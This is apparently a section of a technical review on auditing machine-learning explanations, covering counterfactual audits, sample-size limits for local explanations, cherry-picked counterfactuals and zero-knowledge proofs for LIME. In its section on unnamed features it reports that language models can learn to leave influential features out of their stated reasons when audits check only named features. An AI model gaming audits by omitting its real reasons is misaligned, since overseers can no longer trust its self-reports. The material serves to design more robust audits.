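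*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that if the provider is honest, one counterfactual can settle whether a linear classifier uses a feature. The counterfactual nearest in straight-line distance changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. Testing random pairs of applicants who differ only in sex takes longer. If the label differs in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. But the counterfactual test depends on the model being linear and on that measure of distance. It fails for models such as the law-school network, which apparently used race even though some counterfactuals left race unchanged.

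Direct testing also depends on the provider's honesty. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that ordinary black-box fairness audits assume the provider gives the auditor the model's real answers. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), an auditor without direct access to the model can detect altered answers only if she already has some idea of what they should look like.

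### How many explanations an auditor has to collect

Some auditors cannot query the model. A group of rejected applicants, for example, might pool their applications, decisions and explanations to check whether the explanations match the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how much data such a group would need.

They treat an explanation as a region around the item and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the classifier's labels inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains every item that satisfies its conditions, and the rule gives them all the same label. For gradients and LIME, the region is roughly a small ball around the item, and the rule is a linear classifier.

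The local loss of an explanation is the share of items in the region for which the rule gives the wrong label:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\big)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *R*<sub>*x*</sub> is the region, *g*<sub>*x*</sub> is the rule, and μ is the distribution from which the items come. Suppose a lender explains a refusal by saying that it refuses everyone under 30 who earns less than €25,000. If the pooled data include 100 such people and the lender approved 20 of them, the local loss is about 0.2. The auditor decides how much local loss is too much, say γ, and then estimates the share of explanations that reach that level:

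$$L_\gamma=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(L(x)\ge\gamma\big)$$

A provider could always get a local loss of zero by shrinking the region until it contained only the item itself, but the explanation would then only repeat the label. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure the share of the data that each item's region covers. The smallest of these shares is the method's locality, λ.

The smaller the region a rule covers, the more data the auditor needs, because she can test the rule only on other items in that region. A sample of 10,000 applications will include about 100 from a region that covers 1% of applicants, but probably no one besides the original applicant from a region that covers one in a million.

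The auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions that contain one or two items each. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this cannot work in general. For any auditing procedure, they can find a classifier and a set of explanations for which a few items in a region reveal nothing about the quality of its rule. If ε is the larger of the two errors that the auditor is willing to tolerate (one in the threshold γ, the other in the estimated share), her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time whenever the number of items *n* satisfies

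$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. The amount of data she needs therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The constants make the guarantee less dramatic than it looks. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a locality of one in a billion, the values in the proof rule out reliable audits only up to about 73,000 items. Larger audits may fail too, but the theorem does not show it. It also requires at least one continuous feature, such as income, so it does not directly cover abstracts described by which words they contain.

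They also prove that an audit is feasible if the regions are large enough. The auditor divides her items into two groups and tests the explanations of the first group on the items in the second. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of items she needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance for the share. This again grows in proportion to 1/λ, so locality is the main obstacle and no cleverer analysis of the same data could remove it.

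### An example with three spheres

To show how small the regions can be, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset whose items lie on three concentric spheres of almost equal size. The classifier gives one label to the middle sphere and the other label to the inner and outer ones. For any explanation of an item on the outer sphere that consists of a ball and a linear rule, either the rule is wrong for at least one in six of the items in the ball, or the ball covers at most a fraction 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the data, where *d* is the number of features.

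A large ball contains curved pieces of the spheres, and no flat boundary can separate their labels well. A small ball avoids the curvature but contains very little data, because the surface of a sphere in 20 dimensions has 19 dimensions, and shrinking a patch to a third of its width divides its area by about 3^19, or roughly a billion.

| Features | Largest share of the data covered by an accurate explanation | Random items expected until one falls inside |
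|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 1/81 | at least 81 |
| 10 | 1/19,683 | at least 19,683 |
| 20 | 1/1,162,261,467 | at least 1,162,261,467 |

With 20 features, as many as in the German Credit dataset, the auditor would expect to need more than a billion applicants to find one on whom to test the rule.

The spheres are an artificial example, and accurate explanations of real data may cover much more. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of photographs are similarly local, because a linear rule fitted around one photograph would work for almost no others, but they did not measure this. They think anchors can be audited on tables with few features.

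Their results apply to auditors who see only the outputs for randomly drawn items. A researcher whose hosted model is still running can write her own test items, for example by deleting a word from an abstract, so she is much better placed to detect an unfaithful explanation than a group of rejected applicants. The results also don't cover SHAP, because its values do not correspond to any clear region or rule.

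Even a successful audit of this kind would not show that an explanation is trustworthy. The misleading explanation "contains both words" has a local loss of zero and a perfect sufficiency score for the either-word model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a low local loss as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness.

### Selecting a convenient counterfactual

A provider can also mislead with explanations that are all true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the fictional example of Alice, whose loan application Bob has rejected. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob has said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible,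 so by his own standard he should have given her the second explanation.

Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it does not rank first by the criterion the provider actually uses. In practice, an auditor knows only the criterion the provider states, and the provider can choose which one to state after seeing the candidates. In another of their examples, the counterfactual that changes the fewest features gives a woman a higher income and changes her sex. The candidate with the smallest overall distance gives her a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age. Both criteria are common and reasonable, so a provider that wanted to avoid mentioning sex could say it ranks by overall distance.

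The detection tests used Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. The provider in these tests avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

| What the auditor has | Result |
|---|---|
| full code, random seeds and a stated criterion of shortest distance | rerunning the code exposed the selection, because some reported counterfactuals were not the nearest |
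| the same, but with fewest changed features as the stated criterion | no discrepancy in the first 10 cases, 8 in the first 100 |
| code without the random seeds | selected and unselected explanations were hard to tell apart |
| explanations only | detection was almost always infeasible |

The second row is more encouraging than the paper's overall conclusion that detection is "extremely limited in practice". If 8% of cases reveal the selection, a random sample of 10 has a 43% chance of including none of them, but a sample of 50 has less than a 2% chance. An auditor with full access can often solve the problem by checking more cases.

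An auditor who doesn't have the random seeds has to allow for variation between runs. Hinns and colleagues ran the software with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactual search, with and without the forbidden features. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the search without those features produced explanations that changed fewer features on average than the search with them. The selected explanations can therefore look better than honest ones by the usual measures of quality.

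An auditor who has only the explanations can catch a provider that lies about using a simple model. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that being a man helps applicants who earn less than €50,000 and harms those who earn more. In a linear model, sex has the same effect at every income, so the bank's claim must be false.

Rerunning a provider's code shows that it can produce the reported explanation, but not whether the provider tried anything else first. Hinns and colleagues therefore want each industry to have standards that fix the procedure and random seeds in advance. Selective reporting is harder to detect than what it conceals. An auditor who can run Bob's model can change the sex on Alice's application and see whether the decision changes, without having to prove that Bob withheld a counterfactual.

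### Why auditors should check unnamed features

Language models can state how much each feature influenced an answer, and an auditor can compare these statements with measured flip rates. Each feature takes several calls to measure, so she may have to check only some of them. Zhang and colleagues show that checking only the features the model named as important, which is the obvious choice, rewards a model for leaving features out.

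In their scheme, the model gives each of *m* features an importance *p*<sub>*j*</sub> between 0 and 1. The auditor measures the flip rate *D̂*<sub>*j*</sub> and computes a score, where 1 is perfect:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(p_j-\hat D_j\big)^2$$

In the example with two job candidates, the model might give 0.1 for identity, 0.7 for lateness, 0.9 for the job's requirements, 0 for qualifications and 0.3 for the wording of the question. The measured flip rates, in the same order, are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 1, so the score is 0.8.

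If the auditor's choice of features does not depend on the model's statements, an accurate statement gets the best score on average. If Δ<sub>*j*</sub> is the true flip rate and *n* the number of trials, the expected penalty for a checked feature is

$$(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The first term measures how inaccurate the statement is. The second comes from sampling error in the measured flip rate, so it applies even to a perfectly accurate model.

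Suppose two features each flip the answer half the time, and the auditor can check only one of them, with three trials. An accurate model receives an average penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If the auditor checks features in proportion to their stated importance, a model that reports zero importance for both is not checked and receives no penalty. A developer that trained its model to do well in such audits would train it to leave out its reasons.

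Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a share of the checks for features chosen regardless of what the model stated. If that share is α in this example, a model that omits both features loses α/3 on average, while an accurate one still loses 0.083. The accurate model therefore loses less once α exceeds 25%. With ten trials per check, sampling error is smaller and the threshold falls to about 9%.

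They recommend a share of 10%, which made accuracy better than omitting every feature in almost all of their test cases. The example shows that 10% can be too little when flip rates are near one half and trials are few. Their theorem also compares accuracy only with omitting every feature, so it doesn't rule out that a model could gain by omitting some. In simulations with a 10% share, however, accuracy beat the partial distortions they tried.

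In a simulation, a program always chose the statement with the best expected score. When features were checked according to their stated importance, the program got 63.1% of them right and falsely stated that the other 36.9% had zero importance. Even the 63.1% probably makes the program look better than it was. Stating zero for every feature avoids all penalties, so the features it got right were probably those with no influence. When 10% of the checks were independent of stated importance, about 98% of the program's statements were accurate, and when all the checks were independent, all of its statements were. Adding a bonus for naming features caused a different error, because the program then claimed that irrelevant features mattered.

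Zhang and colleagues also scored the ordinary statements of five commercial models on four sets of 200 questions.

| Model | Social bias | School arithmetic | Questions about several documents | Yes-or-no questions with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
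| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

A model that answered 0.5 for every feature would score at least 0.75, since no squared error could exceed 0.25. All five models did slightly worse than that on the bias questions, and four did much worse on the yes-or-no questions. Only the arithmetic scores are good evidence that the models could identify what their answers depended on.

In one bias question, Helen did badly in the mathematical part of an interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that John was good at maths and gave gender an importance of zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender feature. An auditor who relied on the stated importances would not have checked gender. This change does not prove bias, because the alteration may also have swapped who did well, which would have changed the correct answer.

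The evidence that real models exploit the checking rule is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues listed several possible statements with the expected reward for each, the models almost always picked the most rewarding one, but that only required finding the largest number in a list. The models adapted much less when given a description of the rule without the rewards. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they did shift towards omission when the checks followed their statements.

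Independent checks also catch unintentional errors, so the advice to auditors is the same whether or not current models behave strategically. Suppose that in every abstract, a model's explanation leaves 17 phrases unnamed, one of which is influential. Checking two of the 17 at random finds the influential phrase 12% of the time in a single abstract, but finds it at least once about 98% of the time over 30 abstracts.

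### Proving that the procedure was followed

Cryptography offers a way to check an explanation without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for LIME that combines two standard tools. A commitment is a published string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them, so the provider cannot later substitute others. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

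For a bank and a loan applicant, the procedure is as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model and to a secret random number. It commits to LIME's settings too, or publishes them.
2. The applicant submits her details with a random number of her own.
3. The bank uses both numbers to generate the altered copies that LIME needs, so neither side can control which copies it gets.
4. The bank sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly with the committed model.
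5. The applicant's computer verifies the proof.

For the step that fits LIME's linear model, the bank proves that its solution is within a small distance of the best possible one. This is faster than finding the solution again inside the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 300 altered copies per explanation. For small neural networks, generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Verifying it took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. They also tested a version for applicants far from the decision boundary, because their altered copies might all get the same label, leaving LIME with nothing to explain. This version first searches for a nearby point with the opposite label and explains the model there, and its proofs took nearly five minutes.

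These computing requirements would be acceptable for a loan decision, but the networks tested had only two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. A language model has billions of weights, and the experiments don't show that the method would be practical at that scale.

A valid proof prevents some of the selection that Hinns and colleagues describe. The bank cannot rerun LIME until it gets a convenient result, because the settings and random numbers are already fixed. But it can still choose convenient settings before committing to them.

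The proof shows that the bank ran the stated procedure on the committed model, but not that the procedure's output is faithful. For example, LIME can give the either-word and both-words models identical coefficients. Both explanations would pass verification, and the recipient still would not know whether deleting "placebo" changes the label. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness requires separate evidence, and that their system cannot detect a model that its owner has trained to have innocent-looking explanations.

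### What wider access would let an auditor test

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model, but leave open what that access should include. Each kind allows different tests:

| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| queries of her own choice | whether the label changes when she edits features, including those that the explanation omits | whether customers get the same answers |
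| explanation code, settings, seeds and reference data | whether the code produces the reported explanation, and whether other reasonable settings produce a different one | what else the provider tried |
| weights and activations | gradients, the effect of changing internal features and, for small networks, formal proofs | what the internal features represent |
| training data and training code | whether the model learned from a shortcut, and how much a retrained model differs | whether the provider disclosed all of the data |

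The first row often matters most for a single label, because it lets the auditor test the explanation's claim directly. To be sure she is testing the model customers use, she could compare its answers with decisions customers have received, or require the provider to commit to the model in advance.

Bordt and colleagues stress that no explanation is uniquely correct, so even an auditor with complete access has to decide which question she wants answered. She can then calculate the answer herself and compare it with the provider's.

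If a company claims trade secrecy, an applicant in the European Union depends on a data protection authority or a court to test the explanation, and neither is likely to do so for every refused loan. Fully testing a random sample of explanations would at least give providers reason to expect that any explanation might be checked.
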